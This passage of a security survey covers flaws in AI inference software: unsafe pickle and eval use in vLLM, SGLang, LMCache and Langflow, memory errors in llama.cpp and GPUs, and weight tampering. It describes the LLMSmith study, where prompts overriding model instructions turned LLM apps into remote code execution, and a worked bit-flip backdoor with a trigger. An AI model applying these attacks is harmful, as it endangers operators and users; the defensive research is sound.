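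The vLLM flaw was also harder to exploit than the one in Llama Stack. The secondary machines in a vLLM cluster connected to the primary machine and unpickled what it sent them, so an attacker first had to control the primary machine or redirect traffic on the local network. The flaw mainly allowed an attacker who had compromised the primary machine to take over the rest of the cluster.

### The same flaw in newer code

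SGLang's fixes were incomplete. In February 2026 Igor Stepansky of Orca Security counted more than 20 calls to pickle's loading function still in its code. Two of them read network messages without authentication, one in the component that generates images and other media (CVE-2026-3059) and one in a component that moves data between separate encoder and scheduler processes (CVE-2026-3060). Operators had to turn these features on, so an ordinary text-only server was not exposed.

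Orca and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, tried repeatedly to contact SGLang's maintainers and got no answer. CERT/CC wrote its own patch, which made the media component accept connections only from the machine it ran on. The patched program also tried to read each message as msgpack first and used pickle if that failed. Orca pointed out that an attacker's pickle message would fail to parse as msgpack and be read as pickle anyway, so only the restriction on connections protected the server. Orca and CERT/CC published the flaws on March 12 without an official fix. By April 7, CERT/CC listed version 0.5.10 as addressing them.

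In July, *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described another SGLang socket that accepts pickle data without authentication, this time in a backup component for models spread over several GPUs. Orca noted that different teams maintain different parts of SGLang, so a fix in one part may not lead to fixes in others.

Other inference software had the same problem in 2026:

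- KTransformers read pickle messages on a scheduler socket open to every network interface. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) lists versions through 0.6.3 as affected and identifies a later code change as the fix.
- LightLLM passed the first message on an unauthenticated connection directly to pickle. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) lists versions through 1.2.0 as affected and gave no fixed version in September.
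- LMDeploy checked the type of each message, but only after unpickling it. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* lists versions from 0.9.2 up to, but not including, 0.16.0 as affected.

The LMDeploy mistake is easy to miss in a code review because there is a check. But it runs too late, because pickle has already followed the sender's instructions to build the object being checked.

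### LMCache

LMCache stores KV cache data so that inference servers such as vLLM can reuse it. In its multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server that worker processes contact through ZeroMQ. The security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in this mode, CVE-2026-105192, on October 7, 2026 (The Hacker News, *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely*, 2026).

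LMCache's developers had already chosen msgpack for their messages, but they had also defined an extension type that used pickle. Msgpack allows such types for data that the format does not otherwise cover. The server unpickled this data while reading a message's arguments, before it checked the message's type, so a stranger could run code on the server by sending a single message.

By default the server listens on localhost, so the attack works from another machine only if the operator has given the server an address that other machines can reach. JFrog's score of 9.8 applies to that configuration. LMCache does not open the port when it runs inside a single vLLM process.

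That condition offers less protection than it seems to, because a separate cache server is meant partly to share data between machines, which requires a routable address. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, made the server listen on every network interface. The official container images also ran LMCache as root, the account with full administrative rights.

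No fixed version existed on the day of disclosure, and test releases of 0.5.6 still had the flaw. The final 0.5.6 release fixed it, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), which listed the release on October 16. This version no longer uses pickle for these messages and accepts only a fixed list of msgpack types. The developers also changed their examples to use localhost and stopped running the containers as root. The new message format differs from the old one, so operators will probably have to upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

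The flaw had been present since version 0.3.9, released in October 2025. JFrog's advisory does not explain how an operator could tell whether someone had exploited it during that year.

### How private the private network is

vLLM leaves the protection of internal traffic to operators and advises them to block every incoming connection except those to the API server. If they do this correctly, an outsider cannot send a pickle message to any of the internal ports.

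Some operators expose ZeroMQ sockets to the public internet. Oligo searched for the distinctive bytes with which ZeroMQ starts a connection and reported thousands of exposed sockets that used no encryption. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, though, and Oligo linked only some of the sockets to inference servers. A socket is also open to this attack only if the program behind it unpickles what it receives, so the figure does not show how many AI servers an attacker could have taken over.

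Better evidence against relying on a private network comes from cases where the operator followed the documentation. One part of vLLM let operators specify a private address for transferring KV cache data between machines. OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) explains that PyTorch ignored this address when it opened its port and listened on every interface. vLLM 0.8.5 fixed this by forcing PyTorch to use the chosen address. SGLang's media component similarly ignored its host address setting and opened the port on all interfaces. A separate firewall would have stopped outsiders in both cases, but an operator who trusted the setting would have had no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

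A firewall also doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside the network, for example through a flaw in another application on the same cluster. JFrog notes that any machine that can still connect to LMCache's port can run code on the server. When machines accept pickle messages over the internal network, an attacker who has compromised one application can take over every machine that runs the model.

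Speed is a better reason to leave out authorization for tensors, which are large and sent constantly, than for control messages. Llama Stack, Max Server and LMCache have replaced pickle in their control messages, and TensorRT-LLM authenticates its own, so the overhead seems acceptable. An isolated network is still worth having, but it should not be the only thing that keeps a stray message from reaching the interpreter.

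### Text evaluated as code

Besides pickle, Python's eval and exec functions can also make a program run data as code. Eval treats a piece of text as an expression and computes the result, while exec runs whole programs. Developers use eval to read a list of numbers or a condition such as "layer is greater than 10" without writing a parser, but the text can also contain a call to any function the interpreter can reach.

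TensorFlow had this flaw in saved_model_cli, a command-line tool for inspecting and running saved models. The tool called eval on input values supplied by the user (CVE-2021-41228). TensorFlow 2.7 added a safe way to read these values but kept the old way for compatibility, and the old way remained exploitable (CVE-2022-29216). Version 2.9 removed the call to eval. TensorFlow's developers considered the impact limited because people run the tool by hand, and someone who can already type commands gains little from injecting another. The danger is greater if a script passes other people's input to the tool.

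Attackers could reach a similar function in SGLang over the network. SGLang has a debugging feature that saves intermediate values from a running model, using a filter expression to select them. The server accepted this expression without a password and passed it to eval. The developers had restricted what the expression could use, but OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) reports that an attacker could escape the restriction and run code in the scheduler the next time the model processed a request.

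The flaw affects only servers where the operator has turned on the feature's network port, which is off by default. It is present in versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22, and OffSeq listed no fixed version on October 16, 2026. Upgrading to 0.5.10 to remove the pickle flaws therefore introduced another possible route to code execution.

Restricting Python's eval is difficult because removing the names of dangerous functions does not remove the functions themselves. An expression can often still reach them through the attributes of a harmless object. A safer approach is to write a small parser that accepts only comparisons and simple values.

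Langflow, a tool for assembling language-model applications from visual blocks, runs users' code by design. One of its web endpoints executed part of any code it received to check whether the code was valid. The developers had limited what would run during this check, but Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, found a way around the limit (CVE-2023-40977) and a similar problem in how Langflow loaded saved project files (CVE-2023-42287). Another disclosure in 2025, CVE-2025-3248, concerned the same endpoint, which people could use without logging in. Langflow 1.3.0 added a login requirement.

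An attacker can also get a language model to write the malicious expression. Models can output a tool call, a structured request for the application to run a certain function with certain arguments. vLLM has separate parsers for the tool-call formats of different models. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) reports that the parser for Qwen3-Coder called eval on arguments whose type it did not recognise. A user who got the model to put code in such an argument could run that code on the server. The flaw, CVE-2025-9141, affected only servers where the operator had enabled tool calling with this parser, and vLLM 0.10.1.1 fixed it.

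### Code written by the model

Many applications run model-written code on purpose. A user might upload a spreadsheet and ask for the average sale in each region. A framework such as LangChain inserts the question into a prompt template, the model writes a short Python program, and the framework runs the program and returns the result. This works better than asking the model to do the arithmetic, but it also lets an attacker turn prompt injection into remote code execution.

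Liu and colleagues built a tool called LLMSmith to find out how common this was. It first looked for vulnerable functions in 11 frameworks. It started from dangerous functions such as exec and eval and worked backwards, rather than mapping all the code. For each dangerous function, it searched for files that mentioned the function, found the code in them that called it, and repeated the search for the callers until it reached a function that application developers would use. This took less than a minute in total. An existing tool, PyCG, did not finish within an hour on four of the frameworks, including LangChain.

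LLMSmith found 51 such chains of calls, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 44 of them could lead to arbitrary code execution. The chains averaged two to six steps, depending on the framework. The team found 20 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every framework except Auto-GPT, which ran generated code in a container. Nineteen allowed code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers had confirmed 17 of the 20 by the time of publication.

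The team then tested 51 applications, 24 with public source code and 27 without. Because a language model may invent the output of a program it never ran, the researchers asked for results that a model could not plausibly guess, such as a cryptographic hash of a random string. Twenty applications returned correct results. The team ran its own code on 16 of them and manipulated the database queries of one other application. Fourteen of the 16 gave the researchers full remote control, and on four they could obtain root privileges.

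The attacks worked on a third of the applications, but this is not an estimate for language-model applications in general, because the team deliberately looked for applications that seemed to use the vulnerable functions. The result also depended heavily on whether source code was available. The attacks worked on 14 of the 24 applications with public code and on 3 of the 27 without it. Of the 34 applications where the attacks failed, 13 were broken, 10 could not run code, and only two blocked the attack with a protection against code execution.

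The tests date from 2023 and 2024, when GPT-3.5 was a typical choice of model, so the success rates are of historical interest, but the ways in which defences failed are still instructive. Attacks on seven of the 16 applications needed no special technique. In seven others, the researchers had to write prompts that overrode the model's instructions or safety training, and in two they had to get around restrictions on the code. Long prompt templates sometimes protected a framework by accident, because they made the model less likely to follow the attacker's much shorter request. PandasAI restricted which Python functions generated code could use, and the researchers bypassed this restriction through Python's built-in features, much as in the later SGLang flaw. They also bypassed a fix in the LlamaIndex framework by using another library.

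Not every fix addressed the cause. Consumer Reports' *Who’s Verifying the Verifier* examined LangChain 0.1.16 because a public database suggested that a patch existed for one of these flaws. The step meant to clean the model's code before running it removed only formatting, such as spaces and quotation marks around it.

The two protected applications avoided the problem by running the generated code in the user's own browser, so an attacker could damage only their own session. But the first start is slow, since the browser may have to download a Python interpreter, and fewer libraries are available. Containers on the server are more flexible but need careful configuration. Other researchers had already found a way out of Auto-GPT's container by overwriting its configuration file (CVE-2023-37273).

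*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) groups LLMSmith with AgentFuzz, which is a later study of agents, and with research on database queries written by models. In all of this work, the model is a new source of untrusted input to a long-known dangerous operation, such as eval or a database command.

Flaws that depend on the model are still a small share of those disclosed. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and checked by hand whether an attack had to go through a language model. Only 41 (1.4%) required this. Most of the rest were familiar software errors in AI projects. The count covers published flaws in shared components, so it excludes mistakes that companies make in their own applications. It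 also excludes cases where the evidence was unclear.

Those 41 flaws were unusually serious, with just over half rated "critical". In 20 of them, the software ran code or expressions that the model had written. Another seven involved database queries written by the model, and seven more involved tools that the model could operate. One of the flaws, CVE-2025-46725, was in Langroid, a framework in which LLMSmith had already found a flaw. An attacker could get the model to write a malicious expression into a query plan, and a data-analysis library would then evaluate the expression.

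Ma and colleagues also asked AI coding agents to repair the flaws, using 20 combinations of agent and model. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. Developers face the same difficulty of securing software without breaking it. They can remove the call to eval from a parser with little loss, but running generated code is the main feature of a data-analysis assistant, so its developers have to contain the code instead.

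## Memory errors and the hijacking of control flow

Replacing pickle with JSON stops a program from running code that arrives in a message. But if the code that reads the message mishandles memory, an attacker can still take over the program by sending only numbers.

### From a bad write to a hijack

A compiled program keeps short-lived data on the stack, a region of memory that grows with each function call and shrinks with each return. Every call adds a block that holds the function's local variables, including small buffers, and usually the return address. Data copied past the end of a buffer can overwrite that address. The function carries on until it finishes, when the processor reads the return address to find its next instruction and jumps to whatever address is now stored there.

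Data that must remain after a function returns goes on the heap, an area of memory that the program requests as needed. Heap objects often contain function pointers, for instance to a routine that later cleans up the object. An overflow from a neighbouring buffer can change such a pointer and so hijack control flow the next time the program calls it.

A use-after-free can have the same result without an overflow. After a program frees an object, it may reuse the memory for new data, possibly data from an attacker. If the program then uses an old pointer to the object, it treats the new data as the object, including any function pointers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026) describes a use-after-free in llama-server, the web server of the llama.cpp project. One thread could destroy the model's vocabulary, the list of its tokens, while another was still using it to process a user's text. The entry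 gives a severity score of 9.2 and mentions a crash or possible code execution. However, the flaw affects only servers configured to sleep when idle, and the attacker's request has to arrive at the right moment.

An attacker who controls the next address still needs useful instructions there, and attackers once supplied their own. Return-oriented programming instead uses gadgets, which are short sequences of existing instructions that end in a return. One gadget might load a number from the stack, and another might write a number to memory. Each return takes its destination from the stack, so an attacker can run gadgets one after another by filling the stack with their addresses.

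### What each defence prevents

A stack canary is a random number that the compiler places between a function's buffers and its return address. The program checks the number just before the function returns and stops if it has changed. An overflow that fills memory in order must overwrite the canary to reach the return address, so the check catches it. Canaries do not protect the heap, and they do not detect a write that skips past them. An attacker who can read the canary can write the correct value back.

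Non-executable memory largely ended the injection of machine code into buffers by preventing a page (a fixed-size block of memory) from being both writable and executable. It does not stop attacks that use gadgets, because gadgets are already in executable pages.

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) loads the program's code, libraries, stack and heap at different addresses each time it starts. An attacker can still overwrite a return address but no longer knows what to write there, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. This protection depends on the addresses staying secret. A library moves as one block, so an attacker who learns the address of one function in it can calculate the addresses of all the others.

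Control-flow integrity checks jumps against a map of permitted ones and does not depend on a secret. It blocks jumps into the middle of a function, where most gadgets begin. To check returns, a program can keep a second copy of each return address in a protected shadow stack and compare the two. Attacks that follow only permitted paths still succeed.

All four defences act after the bad write has happened. At best they turn a hijack into a crash, so a malformed file can still crash a well-defended server.

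### Three frameworks in 2017

Xiao and colleagues gave an early demonstration of a hijack through AI software. They examined TensorFlow 1.2.1, Caffe 1.0 and Torch7. Caffe and Torch7 have since fallen out of use, so the results are now of historical interest. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code, Torch7 more than 590,000 and Caffe more than 127,000. Caffe also relied on more than 130 other libraries, TensorFlow on 97 Python modules and Torch7 on 48 Lua modules.

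The team tested the software mostly by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. It found dozens of flaws, 15 of which received CVE numbers. Eleven were in OpenCV, the image library that Caffe and Torch shared. Two more affected Caffe and were in the image libraries Jasper and OpenEXR. The other two affected TensorFlow and were in NumPy and a Python module for WAV sound files. The NumPy flaw was an infinite loop triggered by an empty list, so a crafted sound file could hang a sample program that classified city noises.

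Xiao and colleagues listed 12 of the 15 flaws only as crashes or denial of service, and the other three as overflows. In their most serious demonstration, they exploited the palette overflow in OpenCV by giving a malformed BMP image to Caffe's sample image-classification program. The program opened a remote shell, a command line through which an outsider can control the machine. The paper does not mention canaries, ASLR or non-executable memory, so it is unclear how much harder these defenses would have made the attack.

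Many of the sample applications took their input straight from a sensor, such as a built-in camera, which makes a malformed file less likely. Xiao and colleagues pointed out that this offers less protection if the camera sends its pictures to a server, because an attacker who works out the protocol can contact the server directly.

All 15 flaws were in libraries that read pictures and sound or handle arrays, and none was in code that computes a neural network. One reason is that decoders are the first code to handle untrusted data, in formats with many optional fields. Another is probably the search method. Xiao and colleagues found that the usual fuzzers, which look for inputs that make a program take a new path, are poorly suited to model code, where new paths are rare. Finding no flaws in the neural-network code was therefore weak evidence that it was safe.

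### A leaked address and an overflow in vLLM

In February 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed a flaw that also involved OpenCV. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, describes two errors that an attacker could combine to run commands on the server.

The first error leaked a memory address. If a user sent vLLM an invalid image, the image library PIL produced an error message that contained the address, and vLLM returned the message to the user. The address was of no use to an attacker on its own, but leaking it removed most of the protection that ASLR provided. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the leak reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight.

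The second error was a heap overflow in a decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also store video frames. vLLM reached this decoder through OpenCV and the video library FFmpeg. The attacker sent the server the URL of a malicious video, which vLLM downloaded and decoded. The overflow then overwrote data next to the decoder's buffer with values the attacker had chosen using the leaked memory address. Without the leak, the overflow would have crashed the server far more often than it gave the attacker control.

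vLLM does not require a password by default. Even if the operator had set an API key, the attack worked through a web route that processed requests before checking the key. GitLab gives a score of 9.8. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, but only on servers running a model that accepts video. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) listed no known exploitation on February 3, though that was only a day after the disclosure.

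The overflow was in a third-party compiled decoder, not in vLLM's own code, which is mostly Python. The leak also shows why an inference server should send users a generic error message and keep the details in its own logs.

### llama.cpp and the empty tensor

llama.cpp is an inference engine in C and C++ that many people use to run models on their own computers. It includes an optional program, the RPC server, that lets one machine do part of the work for another. (RPC stands for remote procedure call, a request to run a function on a different machine.) The client's messages describe tensors, including where they should lie in the server's memory. The server therefore has to check every such address before it reads or writes anything.

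It has repeatedly failed to do so. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024) describes a flaw that let a client write anywhere in memory by supplying an address in a message. Build b3561 fixed this flaw in August 2024. In 2026 a second flaw let clients read and write arbitrary memory, because the server skipped all its bounds checks if a tensor did not specify the buffer it belonged to. Build b8492 fixed the second flaw, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*.

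According to Debian's *CVE-2026-78147*, that fix only made the server reject tensors without a buffer, and the same function still accepted other fields of the message unchecked. Someone reported this in the project's GitHub repository, but GitHub automatically closed the report because nobody had responded.

CVE-2026-137567, disclosed on November 26, 2026, involved another skipped check. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), which reproduces the official description, the server did not check the destination of a copy if the destination tensor had zero elements. Although an empty tensor has no elements that could lie outside the buffer, the server still used the address that came with it, so the copy could land elsewhere on the heap and crash the server or let the attacker run code. ASLR gave little protection because the server gives any client the starting addresses of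 its buffers.

The flaw was present from build b11450 to b12657, so the developers introduced it after fixing the similar one in b8492. In both cases an attacker could avoid the check by sending an unusual tensor. A safer design would check the address and length of every read and write when it happens, whatever the client has said about the tensor.

*Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) credits Min P. Hong of SEWORKS with finding the flaw and dates the fix, build b12658, to November 24. It gives a score of 9.8, while ThreatRoundup gives 9.3 on CVSS 4.0, probably because the two scores use different versions of the scale. Neither source lists any known exploitation. People who run llama.cpp on one machine and have never started the RPC server are not affected. The project's documentation already called the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and warned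 against using it on an open network. That warning is fair, but it leaves operators relying on a private network, the same reliance that made the pickle flaws dangerous.

Reporting flaws to the project has not always worked either. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (2026), Tokarev and Itach of the security company Cyera describe ten flaws in llama.cpp. They could not complete the disclosure process with the maintainers and obtained CVE numbers through VulnCheck instead. When they checked on June 1, five of the ten still had no patch.

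### Protections that GPUs lack

Programs on a server's CPU have had stack canaries, ASLR and non-executable memory for many years. GPUs lack some of these defences, even though CUDA programs can have the same memory errors as other C++ code. Two studies in 2016 found overflows on NVIDIA's GPUs but concluded that attackers could hardly use them to hijack control flow, because the return address was stored in an undisclosed location and code and data seemed to occupy separate memory.

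NVIDIA changed its design in 2017. In *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) found that neither conclusion held for newer chips. They copied out a graphics card's memory and reconstructed its page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations. CUDA programs use several kinds of memory, including global memory for all threads and local memory for each thread's stack. The researchers showed that an out-of-bounds access in one kind could affect data in another, even though each kind has its own instructions and so appears isolated. They also showed that one thread could reach another thread's stack.

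They also found return addresses on the stack, data pages that the GPU would execute, and code pages that a program could overwrite. These weaknesses made both code injection and return-oriented programming possible. To demonstrate this, the team hijacked GPU programs running image classifiers and overwrote the models' weights.

*CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) tested a different NVIDIA card with newer software. The table compares the protections the two teams found.

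| Protection | Guo and colleagues | Roels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable data | Absent | Absent |
| Stack canaries | Absent | Optional, and only in some functions |
| ASLR | Partial, with one code library always at a fixed address | Covers code, including that library |

The fixed library mattered because every CUDA program loads it and it contains gadgets. Guo and colleagues also found that ASLR had no effect when virtual machines shared a card through NVIDIA's vGPU technology, a common arrangement in cloud computing. They reported their findings to NVIDIA in October 2023, and NVIDIA acknowledged them. The later improvements may be a response, though neither paper establishes this.

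The new protections are weaker than their counterparts on the main processor. NVIDIA's compiler adds canaries only to functions that it classes as high-risk, and Roels and colleagues hijacked one that it had left out. They also found that an attacker who can overwrite one byte at a time can guess the canary byte by byte, because a failed check stops only the function on the GPU. The program on the main processor keeps running and starts the next GPU function with the same canary. Guessing the canary's seven random bytes this way takes at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 attempts, whereas guessing them all at once could take up to 256⁷, or about 72 quadrillion. Choosing a new canary for each GPU function would prevent this, and the researchers expect the overhead to be negligible.

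ASLR on the GPU has a similar weakness because it also picks new addresses only when the program starts. It moves all code by the same distance, and CUDA programs often refer to code by relative position, so an attacker may not need the absolute address. Roels and colleagues found 278 ordinary gadgets in the library that every CUDA program loads, compared with the 52 the earlier team had found. The 278 gadgets were enough for arbitrary computation, even assuming NVIDIA had already made data non-executable.

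Both teams assumed that the attacker already had an overflow to exploit, which is the weakest part of the case that GPU hijacks threaten AI services today. Guo and colleagues cite a survey that found 13 overflows in 7 of 175 common GPU programs. But at the time, fuzzing had not revealed an exploitable memory error in the GPU code of a machine-learning framework. Hijacks may also be harder on a GPU than on a main processor, because many CUDA functions never store their return address on the stack.

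More recent work makes that assumption more plausible. *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (2026) reports tens of out-of-bounds errors in open-source CUDA programs and popular libraries. The paper explains that these errors appear only with certain inputs, so tools that detect errors only when they occur during a test run can miss them. Some CUDA programs also divide one buffer among several data structures. A write can then pass from one structure into the next without leaving the buffer, and a tool that checks only the buffer's outer limits will not detect it. *CuFuzz* (2026) found out-of-bounds writes in GPU functions, including one for matrix multiplication, and argues that attackers could exploit such errors through services that pass users' input to a GPU. It presents hijacking as a possibility but gives no working attack on such a service.

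A hijacked GPU program can also endanger the rest of the machine. Recent versions of Linux and NVIDIA's driver let GPU programs use the main processor's memory directly, which makes programming easier. *GHost in the Shell*, by Roh, Choi and colleagues, presents an attack that starts on the GPU and uses this feature to reach the host's memory, along with a mitigation. According to The Hacker News (2026), in another attack, called GPUBreach, an ordinary program uses Rowhammer to flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which lets it read and write all of the GPU's memory. It then exploits memory errors in NVIDIA's driver to gain full control of the computer. The attack works even when the IOMMU, a hardware component that normally limits which memory a device can reach, is on. The attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine, so shared servers are at greater risk than private ones.

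Some of these gaps look easy to close. GPU page tables already have a read-only setting, and when Guo and colleagues turned it on for a page, the GPU blocked writes to it. NVIDIA's driver could do this for all code. Preventing the GPU from executing data is harder because the page tables have no setting for it. Researchers have proposed other protections for GPU memory, but Roels and colleagues found in 2025 that none had come into real use because they were too slow, incomplete or dependent on new hardware. Since then, *WarpGuard* (2026) has applied control-flow integrity to compiled CUDA programs, and *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) has provided a common set of tests for GPU memory protections.

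### Memory-safe languages and existing code

Memory-safe languages prevent the bad write. In ordinary Rust, Go or Python code, an index beyond the end of a buffer causes an error instead of a write, and programs cannot use memory they have released. A decoder in one of these languages would have rejected the oversized palette, and the worst result would have been a failed request. Preventing the write also protects against attacks that change only data, which control-flow integrity does not stop.

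Guo and colleagues cite reports from Google and Microsoft that attribute around 70% of the security issues fixed in their products to memory errors. The share in AI software may well be lower, because so many of its serious flaws come from pickle and eval, and Rust would not have prevented those. Still, the figure suggests that careful programming and testing have not kept C and C++ code safe, even at companies with large security teams.

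The main argument against changing languages is the amount of existing code. Large frameworks contain hundreds of thousands of lines, and engineers have spent years tuning the most important operations. A rewrite would take a lot of work and could introduce new errors. Proving the old code correct instead is infeasible for large AI systems, according to Banerjee and colleagues, because there is too much code, the libraries interact in ways that are hard to model, and all of it keeps changing.

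Checks also slow down code that performs billions of operations per second. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer inspects every instruction as a GPU program runs, which slows the program considerably. A research tool, cuCatch, is much faster, but Guo and colleagues note that neither tool catches every error. Developers can use such tools during testing, but few operators would accept a large slowdown on an expensive GPU.

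Rewriting only part of a system leaves a boundary where errors can still occur. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, had an outer layer in Go and an inference engine in C++. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo, 2025) describes a flaw in which the Go layer accepted an overlong description field from a model file and passed it to the C++ engine, which copied it into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. This caused a heap overflow even though the Go code was valid. hack.lu's *Lethal Language Models* reports that another researcher turned a memory error in Ollama's handling of GGUF model files, which only allowed certain bits to be flipped, into an attack that ran arbitrary code.

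The case for memory-safe languages is therefore strongest for the code that first reads untrusted data. The flaws in OpenCV, vLLM's video decoder, llama.cpp's RPC server and Ollama were all in code that interpreted a file or message from outside. This code is a small part of the AI software stack and usually takes little time compared with the model's arithmetic, so bounds checks would hardly slow the service. A memory-safe replacement should also enforce every limit that the C++ code behind it relies on, which Ollama's Go layer failed to do.

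GPU functions are harder to replace, and validating their input will not catch every error because some mishandle data of a valid size. For those functions, better protection in NVIDIA's hardware and driver seems more realistic than a new language. Meanwhile, operators who depend on an old C++ decoder can run it in a separate process with no access to the network, the model's weights or other users' requests, so an attacker who hijacks it gains very little.

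## Tampering with weights, scores and other data

An attacker who can write to a program's memory can change its answers without hijacking its control flow. Control-flow integrity does not stop such a data-flow attack, because a classifier makes the same jumps in the same order whether a weight is 0.5 or 5,000. Other software may check for strange values and report an error, but a neural network's arithmetic has few such checks and runs on almost any number.

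### Data worth altering

The weights are the most obvious target, but a server keeps other data that affects its answers. Preprocessing settings determine, for example, how the server resizes a picture or adjusts its brightness before passing it to the model. A list of labels maps the number of the predicted class to a word such as "cat". Many language-model servers also hold adapters (small sets of extra weights that tailor one model to different customers) and a table that matches requests to adapters.

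The table below assumes that the server loads its model once, when it starts, and that the attacker changes only the copy in memory.

| Data | How long a change lasts | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores | One request | The user, if they know the right answer |
| Cached state, such as the KV cache | Until the server discards the entry | Users whose requests reuse it |
| Labels | Until a restart | Most users, unless the class is rare |
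| Preprocessing settings | Until a restart | The operator, if accuracy falls enough |
| Adapter table | Until the server rebuilds it | The customer who gets the wrong adapter |
| Weights | Until the server reloads the model | Everyone if the model breaks, perhaps nobody if the change is small |

An attacker who overwrites scores, as Xiao and colleagues described, must do so at the right moment for each answer. Changing the weights takes only one successful write, because servers keep them in memory between requests to save time. If the attacker can also change the weights file on disk, the damage survives a restart.

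### One flipped bit, followed to the answer

Many models store each weight as a 32-bit number. The first bit gives the sign, the next eight give an exponent, and the other 23 give a fraction called the mantissa. The value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction).

A weight of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126 (01111110 in binary) and a fraction of zero. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 254 (11111110), so the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last exponent bit gives 127, and the weight becomes 1. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by only about 0.00000006.

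Suppose a simple program distinguishes cats from dogs using three measurements of a picture. One, c, is evidence for a cat, and another, d, is evidence for a dog. The third, t, is the strength of a texture that appears faintly in most pictures and has little to do with either animal. The program calculates two scores and picks the higher:

cat = 0.5t + c

dog = 0.6t + d

An ordinary picture of a dog might have t = 0.1, c = 1 and d = 2. The table shows how changing the weight 0.5 affects this picture and the same picture with a strong version of the texture added, so that t = 10.

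| Weight | Ordinary picture (cat, dog) | Picture with strong texture (cat, dog) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the original | 1.05, 2.06: dog | 6, 8: dog |
| 1, last exponent bit flipped | 1.10, 2.06: dog | 11, 8: cat |
| 1.7 × 10^38, first exponent bit flipped | 1.7 × 10^37, 2.06: cat | infinity, 8: cat |

With the largest change, the program calls every picture with a trace of the texture a cat. An operator who tested it on a few pictures of dogs would see at once that something was wrong. (The last cat score is infinite because the product is too large for the 32-bit format.)

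The smaller change would pass the same test. It raises the cat score of an ordinary picture by 0.05, which matters only when the two scores are almost equal. But anyone who knows about the texture can now get a picture of a dog labelled as a cat by adding the texture to it. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it is called a trigger. An accuracy check on ordinary pictures is very unlikely to find a backdoor.

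### Changes made through software flaws

In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for flaws that make machine-learning programs give wrong answers without crashing. Ordinary fuzzing tools record crashes but not wrong answers, so the researchers changed the programs they were testing. They suppressed crashes in the code that read the input and added a deliberate crash at the point where the program gave a different answer. They called this "steered fuzzing".

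In one test, the fuzzer started with a portrait in which OpenCV could detect a face. After 10.1 million variations, it produced a picture in which OpenCV found no face, although Google Photos still displayed the face clearly. OpenCV was decoding the file incorrectly, so the face-detection step received a damaged picture. The method worked in all five trials and required no knowledge of the trained model. The team also tried a simple filter that rejected files another image library could not open. It stopped all but 7 of 3,197 pictures that crashed OpenCV, but it did not stop the pictures that hid faces, because these were valid files.

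Their second example is closer to a pure data-flow attack. Malheur is a program that groups malicious software by behaviour, using reports that may arrive in compressed archives. A corrupted archive could make it write outside a buffer and overwrite the table of numbers describing all the samples. One file could therefore change how Malheur grouped samples that other people had submitted, without running any of the attacker's code. An adversarial example, by contrast, normally affects only the model's answer to that example. Stevens and colleagues did not test control-flow integrity, but it would not detect an overwrite like this, which changes only data. They turned off address randomisation for the demonstration, so a real attacker would probably also have needed a leaked address.

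The team found seven bugs in OpenCV, Malheur, scikit-learn and the archive library libarchive, and could exploit all but one. Malheur's developers fixed the overwrite in March 2016, and libarchive 3.2.0 fixed a related flaw that allowed code execution. OpenCV's maintainers had acknowledged three vulnerabilities but not yet fixed them when the paper appeared. Only three of the seven bugs received CVE numbers, and all three allowed code execution or a crash. Maintainers marked many of the others "WONTFIX", including some that led to wrong answers. CVE counts may therefore understate how common such flaws are.

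The Mind Control Attack of 2021 corrupted GPU memory to make predictions in TensorFlow, CNTK and Caffe no better than random guesses. It changed code rather than weights. According to *ShadowScope* (2025), the attacker first exploits a memory error in a GPU program, often by overwriting a function pointer, to run code on the GPU. That code then overwrites the functions that compute the network so that they do nothing. Control-flow integrity on the GPU might have stopped the first step, so the attack is weak evidence about what data tampering alone can do.

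The GPU hijacks by Guo and colleagues, which did change weights, show how much a model's accuracy depends on the new values. The team planted an overflow in a matrix-multiplication function. It could write any value by injecting code, and it chose large ones. When it used return-oriented programming instead, it could choose which weights to overwrite but not the new value, which happened to be small. The table shows each model's accuracy after the team changed 10% of the first-layer weights.

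| Model | Original | Large values | Small values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 87.14% |
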